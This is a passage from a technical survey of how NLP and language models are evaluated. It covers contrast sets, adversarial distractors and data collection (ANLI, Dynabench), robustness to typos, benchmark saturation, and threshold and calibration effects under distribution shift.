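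| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Is an argument for or against a claim? (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Questions that need arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Statements about two photos (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Attaching phrases (parsing) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

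Across all ten datasets, models scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals. To check whether the edited examples were simply harder, the researchers took the tests for four datasets themselves, using sets that others had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points on the same datasets. The largest human drop was on Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, where greater difficulty may explain part of the model's 15-point drop.

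Gardner and colleagues point out that failing a contrast set shows that a model's decision boundary is wrong, but passing one does not show that the boundary is right, because nobody can write every possible edit.

### How much consistency to expect

Consistency scores look alarming partly because a set counts only if the model gets every item in it right. If a model is right on 90% of items, each set has four items, and the errors are independent, it gets a whole set right with probability $0.9^4$, or about 66%. With the same accuracy, consistency could be as high as 90% if the model got every item wrong in some sets and every item right in the rest, or as low as 60% if no two errors fell in the same set.

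A consistency score is hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy and the size of the sets. BoolQ's sets contain nearly six items on average. If every set were that size and errors were independent, consistency would be about 17%. The model's consistency is 59%, so its errors must be concentrated in certain sets.

The parser's result is the opposite. Its consistency was only 17.3%, while independent errors on its two-item sets would give $0.647\times0.460$, or 30%. The three scores imply that it got both versions right in 26 of the 150 sets, both wrong in 10, and exactly one right in 114. There were usually only two reasonable attachments, so in most of those 114 sets the parser must have given both versions the same attachment. Gardner and colleagues concluded that it had a fixed preference for each combination such as "demanded talks with", regardless of the words that followed.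 When an edit changes the right answer, consistency well below the independent baseline suggests that the model is ignoring the edit.

### Using edited examples for training

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers rewrite IMDb reviews to reverse the sentiment without making unnecessary changes. The researchers then added the revised reviews to the training data, a method called counterfactual augmentation. Someone who turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one will usually leave the word "horror" in place, so the word appears with both labels and stops predicting either.

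A linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews scored 80.0% on originals and 51.0% on revised reviews. When trained on both kinds, it scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on revised reviews. The revisions also helped on new sources. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews after training on the mixture and 80.0% after training on the same number of original reviews. However, another BERT model classified reviews as revised or original with 77% accuracy, so the edits introduce patterns that a model might learn to use.

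Scores also depend on who writes the edits. The experts in Gardner and colleagues' study revised the same reviews as the crowd workers. In both studies, a BERT model scored 93–94% on the original reviews, but accuracy fell to 88.3% on the crowd workers' revisions and 84.2% on the experts'.

For SNLI, workers rewrote each premise twice, once for each of the other two labels, and left the hypothesis unchanged. A classifier that is given only the hypothesis gives the same answer for all three versions, so it is right on exactly one of them. Its accuracy on the revisions should therefore be half its error rate on the originals. Kaushik and colleagues' hypothesis-only model was wrong on 31% of the originals, which predicts 15.5% accuracy on the revisions, and it scored 15.4%. BERT, which is given both sentences, fell from 90.4% on the originals to 54.3% on the revisions. If it had not used the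 premise, it would have scored about 5% on the revisions.

### One distracting sentence

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) describes an influential early test using edits that should not change the answer. The test is based on SQuAD, where a model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Jia and Liang ended the paragraph with an added sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. A program changed names, numbers and other key words in the question, invented an answer of the right type, and combined the altered question and invented answer into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar.

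One question asks which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. Adding the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage changed a model's answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

Across 16 published models, the average F1 score, which gives credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Part of that drop occurred because the procedure tried up to five sentences on each model and kept the one that lowered its score the most. With one sentence picked at random, the models' average still fell to 46.6, while people's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2.

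Jia and Liang concluded that the models were not sensitive enough, because they failed to notice that the names and numbers in the added sentence differed from those in the question. In 96.6% of the failures they analysed, the wrong answer came from the added sentence. Because the same failures could also suggest that the models were too sensitive to irrelevant text, an edit can reveal a problem without identifying its cause.

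Training one model on similar sentences raised its score on the test from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang used different invented answers and moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual invented answers.

### Typos, quotation marks and paraphrases

Those models are older than BERT. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, March 2026) tested how current language models respond when the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks are paraphrased or given typos, extra spaces or extra punctuation. The table gives average accuracy on the unedited questions and the change in percentage points for some of the edits.

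| Model | Unedited | Typos | Quotation marks at both ends | Worst of three paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | −9.3 | −0.8 | −5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −4.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 78.5% | −8.5 | −16.5 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 66.4% | −7.5 | −6.7 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | −21.6 | +1.8 |

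The two commercial models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Both handled quotation marks better than the open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.5 also lost less to typos than any open-weight model, but GPT-5 lost as much as the worst of them. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step before answering helped only a little, reducing its average loss on the most damaging word-level edits from 2.8 points to 2.4.

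The edits rarely made a question unanswerable. A language model checked 2,400 of the riskiest edits and found five that removed or altered crucial information. Its judgements mostly agreed with those of three human experts on a smaller sample. The typo test is severe, though, because each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo by default, a much higher rate than most users produce.

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This may be less serious than it sounds, because any change of order counts, even between two nearly tied models.

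The edits can also cause failures that have little to do with understanding. In a programming test, splitting words in the prompt led models to copy the broken spelling into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", which kept the program from running.

Romanou and colleagues also measured how often the same question goes from right to wrong between versions. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers question $D$ correctly in version $P$, and 0 if not. The variance of $Y$ then splits into two parts:

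$$\text{Var}(Y)=\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big].$$

The first part is large if some questions are reliably harder than others, and the second is large if the result for a question depends on the version. If the second part's share is 0%, edits never matter, and if it is 100%, all questions are equally hard and every error depends on the version. The share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits on the effect of the edits, because the models answered each version only once and some changes may come from randomness in text generation.

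### Does robustness come with mastery?

Romanou and colleagues conclude that robustness "cannot be inferred from mean performance alone". In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues had argued in February 2026 that it mostly can be, because models answer consistently once they have mastered a task. They concluded that researchers could spend less effort measuring robustness separately.

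They tested nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science questions. They ran each example in 24 configurations, combining two paraphrases of the prompt, two different numbers of sample answers, two settings for the randomness of the output, and three levels of noise, such as tabs instead of spaces. A model is consistent on an example if it gives the same answer all 24 times. Unlike Gardner and colleagues' score, this measure does not require the answer to be right.

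Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDb, the models were 95–97% accurate and were consistent on 81–94% of the reviews. If their errors had been independent, they would have been consistent on only 33–54%.

Beating that baseline is a weak result, however, because the baseline treats all examples as equally hard. Suppose a model is always right on 94% of reviews and flips a coin on the other 6%. Its accuracy is 97% and its consistency is about 94%, far above the 48% that independent errors would give, even though its answers on the hard reviews are random. Even on a task where the models were wrong at most 5% of the time, 6–19% of the reviews got more than one answer.

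The conflict with Brittlebench is partly about what to measure. The chance that a model is right on one version of a question and wrong on another, with both versions picked at random, is

$$2\,p\,(1-p)\,s,$$

where $p$ is accuracy and $s$ is the share of variance that depends on the version. With $s$ at one half, this chance is 21% for a model with 70% accuracy but only 3% for a model with 97%. Changes of this kind can therefore become rare as a model masters a task, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue, even if Brittlebench's share stays the same.

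*Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), a study of edits to logic questions, also found that consistency depends on the task. The edits barely changed average accuracy, but they did change individual answers. Even the larger reasoning models changed answers on a dataset of hard law-school admission questions, though they were highly stable on an easier set of deduction puzzles.

### Where accuracy does not predict consistency

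The fit of 92.4% is less useful for choosing between two models. The models' scores ranged from 34% to 97%, mostly because some datasets are much harder than others. As with accuracy on the line, models with similar scores can still differ a lot even when the fit over such a wide range is close.

The clearest case is a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They performed within one point of each other on BoolQ, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. With 100 questions, each figure has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. The two models also differed widely in consistency on MMLU, where their performance was six points apart. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge the exception but consider such differences modest compared with the overall trend. The trend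 is little help to a developer choosing between these two models, because the main difference between them doesn't show up in their BoolQ accuracy.

A model can also be consistently wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found further support in an existing benchmark of questions about tables, which measures robustness by how little a model's score on each example varies. On its financial questions, the least accurate of 14 models, Llama 3.1 8B, was right 4% of the time but had the highest robustness score, 0.63. The most accurate model was right 47% of the time and had a robustness score of 0.59. The correlation between accuracy and robustness was about −0.1 across all 14 models, but 0.6 without Llama 3.1 8B.

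A larger limitation is that all 24 configurations preserve the meaning of the question, so a model that ignored the question and always gave the same answer would be perfectly consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues note that their conclusions may not extend to edits that change the meaning, and an older experiment shows how much results on the two kinds of edits can differ.

In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) took sentence pairs from SNLI and swapped a word in the premise with a related word in the hypothesis. For example, if the premise describes a game at sunset and the hypothesis describes one at sunrise, the pair is still a contradiction after the swap. When the swapped words were opposites, as they are here, the ESIM model's accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 93.3%, as if it had learned that when one word is the opposite of another, the reverse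 is also true.

Other swaps can change the label. For example, "a girl on a footbridge" entails "a girl on a bridge", but swapping the two words makes the pair neutral, because the bridge may not be a footbridge. When swaps between a general and a more specific word changed the label, ESIM was right only 31.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues also replaced one of the opposites with a word related to the other, such as "young" with "aged" where the premise had "elderly". In one set of these edits that changed the label, 100 of ESIM's 131 errors repeated its prediction for the original pair. ESIM therefore probably scored high on the swapped opposites largely because the swap didn't affect its predictions.

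## Test data collected to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people write new examples, see the model's answer to each one, and change their approach until the model fails. This lets them find weaknesses they didn't suspect in advance. Someone trying to fool a cow and camel classifier that relies on the background might submit blurred photos and half-hidden animals before discovering that a camel on grass fools it every time. The drawback is that a test made from one model's failures can be specific to that model, which is why Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the process when they edited test examples by hand.

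### Writers, a model and checkers

*Adversarial NLI* describes how its researchers collected each example in the ANLI dataset:

1. A crowd worker, the writer, receives a short passage as the premise and a target label, such as entailment.
2. The writer composes a hypothesis that fits the label but might mislead the model.
3. The model answers at once, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
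4. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later ones. If it is wrong, the writer suggests a reason.
5. Two other people check the label of any example that fooled the model, and a third breaks ties. The researchers discard examples that remain in dispute.

In one case, the passage mentioned a Mexican journalist's assassination and the target label was entailment. The writer's hypothesis was that another individual "laid waste to" him. The model predicted "neutral", perhaps because it had not learned the phrase, but both checkers chose entailment.

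The first round used a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI. For the second, the researchers trained several copies of the stronger RoBERTa on those datasets, a fact-checking dataset and the first round's examples. They tested each attempt against a randomly chosen copy so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single one. For the third round, the researchers added the second round's examples to the training data and took passages from news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia.

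| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples the model got wrong | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Wrong, and checkers confirmed the label | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The test sets contain only confirmed model failures, so the first round's model scored 0% on its own test set. The later rounds' models scored about 20% on theirs, because those rounds used several copies of a model and one copy can be right where another fails. The researchers then trained three kinds of model on all the data, including ANLI's training examples.

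| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |

The writers' methods changed between rounds. In a hand analysis of 500 examples from each round, 38% of the first-round examples depended on numbers or dates, compared with 10% of the third-round examples. The models may have improved at numbers, but the third round's passages also came from different sources. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) later labelled the types of inference in all three development sets.

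### Filtering without writers

Adversarial filtering automates the selection and applies it to examples that already exist. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, explain a version called AFLite. A model such as BERT first turns each example into a list of numbers. A program then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, has them label the rest, and calculates how predictable each example $i$ is:

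$$\tilde p(i)=\frac{\text{number of correct predictions for } i}{\text{number of predictions for } i}.$$

It deletes the most predictable examples and repeats the process until few exceed a threshold.

SWAG (2018) and HellaSwag (2019), two multiple-choice tests of common sense, used variants of this method. Language models generated the incorrect answer options, and filtering removed the questions that were easy for a model. HellaSwag used stronger models than SWAG did.

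Filtering is cheaper than paying writers, but it can't find a kind of failure that is missing from the original pool. It can also leave shortcuts in place. For example, Chandak and colleagues' small model scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag, without seeing the question.

### Rounds without a fixed end

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) proposed to keep adding rounds of data collection as models improve. Their web platform began with NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech, and other research groups later added their own tasks (*Dynatask*, 2022). In a fourth round for NLI, writers tried to fool models with two different architectures at once. In the sentiment task, people who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied examples than people who wrote from scratch.

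Trained analysts wrote four rounds of entries for a hate speech model, and the researchers retrained it after each round. For about half of the entries after the first round, the analysts also made a small edit that reversed the label, as in a contrast set. Across the project, 44% of entries were confirmed model errors.

### Where scores stand

In 2020 GPT-3 scored barely above chance on ANLI with a few examples in its prompt. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six base models, which are not yet trained to follow instructions, and none exceeded 70% on ANLI's third round. Their scores were poor without examples in the prompt and improved sharply with just one. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, in the study that removed nouns from test examples, also report scores from November 2026 on the intact examples.

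| Study | Test data | How the models answered | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial NLI* | Round 3, test set | After training on ANLI | 48.3% (XLNet) |
| Madaan and colleagues | Round 3, development set | With a few examples in the prompt | At most 70% |
| Talman and Chatzikyriakidis | Average of three test sets | One word, no examples | 75.2% (Qwen3.8-27B) |
| Talman and Chatzikyriakidis | First 400 items per task | After reasoning | 77.9% (Grok 4.7) |

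These figures do not form a single trend. For most models, the first round is much easier than the others, so their average over three rounds is higher than their score on the third. The original RoBERTa averaged 55.7% over the three rounds but scored 44.4% on the third, so Qwen, which averaged 75.2%, could have scored below 70% on the third. The prompts also differ. Grok's score has a standard error of up to about 2 points, so its 2.7-point lead over Qwen could be due to chance. Neither of the two later studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

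### Harder for one model than for its rivals

Before any training on ANLI, RoBERTa was about four points better than BERT on MNLI but worse on ANLI's second and third rounds, where it scored 25.4% and 22.1% against BERT's 28.9% and 28.8%. A test that was merely difficult would lower a model's score to the 33% expected from guessing, so scores well below that suggest that the writers had found examples that RoBERTa in particular gets wrong.

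Testing only on examples that fool one model can reverse the ranking of models. Suppose model A is right on 90% of ordinary examples, and a test keeps only the 10% it gets wrong. Model B is more accurate than A on ordinary examples but shares many of its mistakes, while model C is less accurate than A but makes unrelated mistakes. C can then score higher than B on the test.

| Model | All examples | A's failures only |
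|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% |
| B (5 of its 8 points of error are also A's) | 92% | 50% |
| C (errors unrelated to A's) | 85% | 85% |

Bowman and Dahl (2021) warn in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting test data to fool a model rewards researchers for building models that are different rather than better.

Phang and colleagues filtered the evaluation sets of four datasets with each of 18 models in turn, then ranked all 18 on the examples that remained. Almost every model fell in the ranking, usually by several places, when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next. With the strongest filter, every model scored between 35% and 45% on MNLI, where most had scored 80–90% before filtering.

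Some of that instability is expected, because when 18 models score within ten points of each other, a few examples can change their order even if the test is unbiased. The evidence of unfairness is weaker for data written by people, because the writers had targeted only two of the 18 models. ANLI's second and third rounds were also hard for every other model except the largest versions of DeBERTa, a later encoder. Kiela and colleagues suggest using several architectures as targets, which should make the test less specific to any one of them, but they concede that nobody can include models that don't exist yet. The simplest precaution is to leave the target model, and others built on the same pretrained network, out of the comparison.

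### What the failure rate estimates

The model used in ANLI's third round was wrong on 9% of MNLI. When people tried to fool it, 8.6% of their examples were confirmed errors. On the test set made from those errors, it was wrong 80% of the time. The last figure is high because the test set left out nearly all the examples the model got right, so it does not estimate how often the model would fail for ordinary users. The 8.6% figure does not estimate this either, because ordinary users rarely try ten phrasings in search of a mistake.

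Bowman and Dahl add that selecting examples the target model gets wrong can remove whole skills from a test. If that model already handles simple negation, few examples of it will remain in the test, and a later model that has trouble with simple negation will lose almost no points. They would rather improve conventional test sets by checking labels more carefully and including either harder examples or many more examples.

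Kiela and colleagues reply that the worst case matters more than the average for critical systems that people interact with. They also recommend testing on the newest round, all earlier rounds and good conventional test sets. Dynabench's own leaderboard followed this advice, scoring NLI models on SNLI, MNLI and all three ANLI rounds (*Dynaboard*, 2021). Testing on all of these sets covers the missing skills, as long as readers look at the separate scores.

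Bowman and Dahl see a use for adversarial competitions, in which people attack several systems and the organisers compare how hard it is to find valid failures for each. This avoids the unfair ranking, because every system faces its own attackers. The comparison is only fair if the attackers are equally skilled and the passages equally difficult. In ANLI, for example, the comparison between rounds depended on the passages. The confirmed error rate rose slightly from the second round to the third, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell from 8.1% to 6.9%.

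### Disputed labels

Selecting a model's errors also selects errors in the labels. Suppose 2% of examples have a wrong label, and a model disagrees with every one of those labels. It also makes mistakes on a share $e$ of the correctly labelled examples. Among all its apparent errors, the share caused by wrong labels is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.98\,e}.$$

The share of apparent failures that come from bad labels rises as the model improves, from 20% at $e=8\%$ to 51% at $e=2\%$.

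The checkers are there to catch these cases. They rejected 38% of the model's apparent errors in ANLI's first round and about half in the next two rounds. Among the examples that passed, an expert flagged 3–4% as ambiguous or debatable. One example that passed paired the sentence "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" with a passage that defines melee weapons as those for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The writer and two checkers called the sentence a contradiction, and one checker called it neutral.

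Automatic filtering has no such check. SNLI and MNLI include labels from five people for each evaluation example. Phang and colleagues found that those people agreed less on the examples left by stronger filters. These examples could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Disputed labels make scores near the top of a benchmark harder to interpret. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI examples where their largest model's answer differed from the label, and found all of them somewhat open to interpretation. They did not repeat this check for ANLI, where even the best model disagrees with about a quarter of the labels. If the expert's figure of 3–4% is right, most of those disagreements are the models' mistakes.

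### Training on the failures

Developers often add adversarial examples to a model's training data and then present the model as more robust. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this claim with a randomised experiment. They gave crowd workers the same Wikipedia passages and assigned each worker at random to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. Workers earned a bonus for every question that fooled the model. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

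The researchers then built training sets of equal size and trained several models on each. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer.

| Training questions | Questions that fooled BERT | Ordinary questions | Original dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 67.9% | 41.4% |
| Random sample from people trying to fool BERT | 48.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| Random sample from people with no model | 42.9% | 74.4% | 51.0% |

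The first two rows come from the same writers. Training only on their questions that fooled BERT lowered the score on the original dataset by nine points and raised it by only one on questions that fooled BERT, so most of the harm came from keeping only those questions. Training on adversarial questions usually helped on adversarial questions from an earlier study, by 6 to 9 points for RoBERTa. But on 12 question-answering datasets from other sources, models trained on adversarial questions typically did worse than models trained on ordinary ones. Adding the original training data brought scores on the original dataset back up, but the pattern on the other 12 was similar.

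That experiment covers one task and one round of collection. Phang and colleagues cite later work in which many successive rounds did produce better models. The hate speech model from the last of four rounds on Dynabench scored 94% on HateCheck. Perspective, the best model in the original HateCheck study, had scored 76.6%. People wrote HateCheck's short sentences to expose weaknesses in models, so they may resemble the analysts' entries more than they resemble real posts.

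The results for ANLI are similarly mixed. Adding its training data to the other training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the numerical reasoning stress test from 62% to 81%, but changed accuracy on the negation and word overlap tests by less than one point. Replacing ordinary examples with an equal number of ANLI examples raised accuracy on ANLI's third round from 27% to 42% and barely changed accuracy on SNLI and MNLI.

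### Does such a test last longer?

The makers of ANLI designed it to outlast earlier benchmarks. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how 60 language benchmarks, including ANLI and HellaSwag, reach saturation, the point where a test no longer separates the best models. With $s_1$ and $s_5$ for the scores of the best and fifth-best models and $n$ for the number of test examples, their index is

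$$S=e^{-\left((s_1-s_5)/SE\right)^2},\qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}}.$$

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

That count depends heavily on the formula's standard error, which divides by $\sqrt n$ instead of the usual $n$ to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 78% and the fifth-best 74% on a test of 3,200 examples, the size of ANLI's. The index is then 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With $n$, it would be almost zero, because four points is a clear difference on that many examples. When Akhtar and colleagues tried dividing by $n$, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category, out of five.

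In the analysis, saturation was most consistently related to a benchmark's age and size, but the relation with size is partly built into the formula, and the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Private test data made no measurable difference, though only four benchmarks had it.

They suggest that adversarial or continually updated collection helps a benchmark last, but they did not test adversarial collection as a separate factor. Their figures for updated benchmarks are discouraging. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly, had an index of 0.99 even though the best models scored only about 79% on it. LiveCodeBench, a similar benchmark, had an index of 0.77.

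Humanity's Last Exam, which excluded questions that leading models could already answer, had a low index of 0.22. Selecting questions that current models fail guarantees a low starting score, but scores on this benchmark still rose quickly. The best model in its January 2025 paper scored 8%, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, in November 2026.

Scores on ANLI have risen more slowly, but the way its data was collected may not be the reason. Madaan and colleagues note that developers rarely use NLI tests to evaluate large language models, so they have had little reason to optimise for ANLI. Its makers also said they could collect another round if the test saturated, but new rounds get more expensive as models improve. An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.64 for MNLI, and the average time needed to find each confirmed model failure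 rose from 199 seconds in the first round to 355 in the second.

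## Thresholds, calibration and groups when the data change

A classifier's measured performance can fall on new data for three reasons. The model may have become worse at ranking positives above negatives. It may still rank them well but give scores that are now too high or too low for the threshold in use. Or positives may have become rarer, which lowers precision even if the error rates stay the same. Finding out how much each contributes is useful because the remedies differ. Worse ranking calls for a better model, a misplaced threshold only has to be reset, and arithmetic can correct the predicted probabilities for a change in class frequency.

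Many studies report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate (TPR):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{TPR}}{\text{precision}+\text{TPR}}$$

F1 depends on ranking, threshold and class frequency all at once, so a fall in F1 doesn't show which of them changed.

### A fake-news test that needs no reading

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular corpus of 21,417 real news articles from Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it.

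A model that saw only the "subject" field of each article had an F1 of 1.000. The real articles have two subject labels and the fake ones have six others, so the field alone shows whether an article is real. The name "Reuters" also appears in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones. In a random split, 19% of the test articles are exact copies of training articles.

Removing all three giveaways lowered a logistic regression's F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981, because the publishers' house styles remained. Words such as "said" and weekday names pointed to Reuters, while "video", "featured" and "Getty" pointed to the websites. The model still scored 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 most heavily weighted words.

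Verma then trained on some subjects and tested on others. The real articles were about politics in the training set and world news in the test set, and the fake articles also came from different subject categories in the two sets. The table shows results for the best linear classifier, with false positive rates calculated from the other figures.

| | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test articles that are fake | 46.1% | 11.9% |
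| ROC AUC | 0.9995 | 0.987 |
| True positive rate | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| False positive rate | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Precision | 99.3% | 70.1% |
| F1 | 0.991 | 0.807 |

### Splitting the fall into parts

To see how much of the 18-point fall in F1 came from class frequency, Verma randomly removed real articles from the new-topic test until fake articles again made up 46.1% of it. With the same model and threshold, F1 rose to 0.943. Verma concluded that most of the fall came from class frequency and the threshold, and treated the 5-point drop in average precision, from 0.9995 to 0.948, as the actual loss of ranking ability.

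That conclusion gives class frequency too much of the blame. If the model had kept its original error rates while the share of fake articles fell to 11.9%, its precision would have been

$$\frac{0.119\times0.988}{0.119\times0.988+0.881\times0.0057}=0.959,$$

and its F1 would have been 0.973. Class frequency alone therefore costs less than 2 points. Another of Verma's tests supports this. When the model was trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones, only 11.3% of the test articles were fake, and F1 was still 0.977.

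Resampling recovered nearly 14 points because it removed the combined effect of rarer fakes and a tenfold higher false positive rate. Either change alone does limited damage. Average precision also tends to fall when positives become rarer, so it isn't a pure measure of ranking here either.

Changing one thing at a time splits the total change in F1 into parts that add up. The sequence starts with the original F1, followed by the F1 recalculated for the new class frequency, the best F1 that any threshold could achieve on the new data, and finally the F1 at the threshold in use. The table shows this split for the linear model and for DistilBERT, a small version of BERT that Verma trained on the same articles.

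| | Linear model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar topics | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Same error rates, 11.9% fake | 0.973 | 0.999 |
| New topics, best threshold | 0.889 | 0.802 |
| New topics, original threshold | 0.807 | 0.259 |

For the linear model, class frequency accounts for about 2 points, worse ranking for 8 and the misplaced threshold for 8. For DistilBERT, worse ranking accounts for about 20 points and the threshold for 54. These shares are approximate and would change if the steps came in a different order. Finding the best threshold requires labels from the new topics, which a developer may not have.

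DistilBERT outperformed the smaller model on familiar topics but did worse on new ones, where it flagged about 77% of the real articles as fake. Its validation F1 was 0.9995 because the validation articles came from the training topics. On new topics, its F1 averaged 0.26 over five runs, so the failure wasn't due to one unlucky training run. Verma attributes it to the larger model learning the publishers' styles more precisely. The comparison covers only one pretrained model with standard settings, so it doesn't show that larger models generally do worse.

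### What ROC AUC revealed and what it hid

On the new topics, ROC AUC correctly showed that both models still ranked most articles well, and that the linear model was now better than DistilBERT, with 0.987 against 0.965. The linear model's small fall from 0.9995 means that its share of wrongly ordered pairs rose about 25-fold, from 0.05% to 1.3%.

ROC AUC did not show that the thresholds had stopped working. DistilBERT had a ROC AUC of 0.965 but called most real articles fake. A high ROC AUC on new topics also did not mean that either model could judge whether a story was true, because the same groups of publishers had written the test articles.

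Verma tested the models on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements fact-checked by PolitiFact. All three models had a ROC AUC between 0.54 and 0.57 and were less accurate than labelling every statement "real", which gets 56% right. Their rankings were so close to chance that no new threshold could make them useful. The statements average 18 words and the training articles 415, so some of the failure may come from the change in format rather than source.

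### Correcting for class frequency

If the class frequency changes and nothing else does, a calibrated probability can be corrected without retraining. Let $p$ be the model's probability that a case is positive, $\pi$ the share of positives in training, and $\pi'$ the share in the new population. The corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

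Suppose a model trained on data with 50% positives gives a case a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. In a population with 1% positives, the formula multiplies those odds by 1/99, giving 4 to 99, or a probability of about 0.04. The original score would have to be 0.99 for the corrected probability to reach 0.50.

The formula assumes pure label shift, in which the frequency of each class changes but the distribution of features within each class does not. Flores and colleagues consider this reasonable in many medical settings, where a disease causes the symptoms and only its frequency varies between populations. They consider it less suitable for outcomes that depend on the patient's present features, such as the time until an event.

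Under pure label shift, the true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold stay the same, so a user with some labelled data can check whether the assumption holds. In Verma's test, the false positive rate rose from 0.6% to 5.5%, so correcting for label shift would not have been enough.

A change in class frequency can explain nearly all of a drop in precision. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector with a mean precision of 95.5% on two pools of data in which 100% and 82% of cases were positive. On a third pool, with 10.5% positives, its precision was 18.3%. The third pool's class frequency, the true positive rate measured there and an estimated false positive rate of 36% imply a precision of 17.7%. The 95.5% figure was not good evidence about the detector, because any detector that flags cases in a pool with no negatives has perfect precision there.

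### Probabilities from language models on new tasks

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested how well calibration carries over between tasks. They asked language models to judge answers from eight tasks, including maths, programming and summarisation, and to give the probability that each answer was correct. They then fitted a calibration correction on one task and applied it to another, in 448 combinations of judge and tasks.

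One of the corrections, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of each probability by a constant $T$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac1T\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

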